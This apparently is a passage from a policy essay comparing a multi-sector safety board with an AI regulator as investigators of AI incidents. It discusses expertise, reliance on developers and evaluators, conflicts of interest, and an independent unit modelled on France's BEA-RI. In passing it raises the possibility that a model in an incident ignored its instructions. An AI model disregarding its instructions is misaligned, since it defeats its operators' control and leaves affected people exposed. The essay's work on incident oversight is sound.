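The multi-sector board, by contrast, would have enough work but perhaps not enough people who understood it. Its defenders can reply that the most useful questions about the visa applications need no knowledge of machine learning. An investigator who has spent years investigating ferry and runway accidents would know to ask why the first filing raised no alarm. For questions that do need technical knowledge, the board could hire specialists, as the Dutch Safety Board did for its Citrix investigation.

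This reply is only partly convincing. Investigators have to decide whether the model ignored its instructions or misunderstood them, and whether a new safeguard would also work on the next model. Many of the people who can judge that work for the developers, and outside evaluators such as METR need the developers' permission to see most of what they study. A board that relied on these groups for all its expertise would find it hard to disagree with them. It would need at least a few permanent specialists, and enough money to replace any whom developers hired away.

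The main objection to having an AI regulator investigate incidents is the conflict of interest. The Super Intelligence Force already has a version of this problem, though it is not a full regulator. Companies must report incidents to it, and one of its co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over deceptive products. A developer has to assume that what it tells the task force may reach the commission.

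A regulator could reduce the conflict by putting its investigators in a separate unit, somewhat like France's BEA-RI, with a duty to publish and a chief whose findings nobody can overrule. This would help in ordinary cases, where the regulator had done nothing wrong. But after an incident in a test that the regulator had approved, the unit's staff would have to criticise colleagues who might one day be their managers. They might do so, but the State Department, the Philadelphia police and everyone else affected would have to trust that they had.
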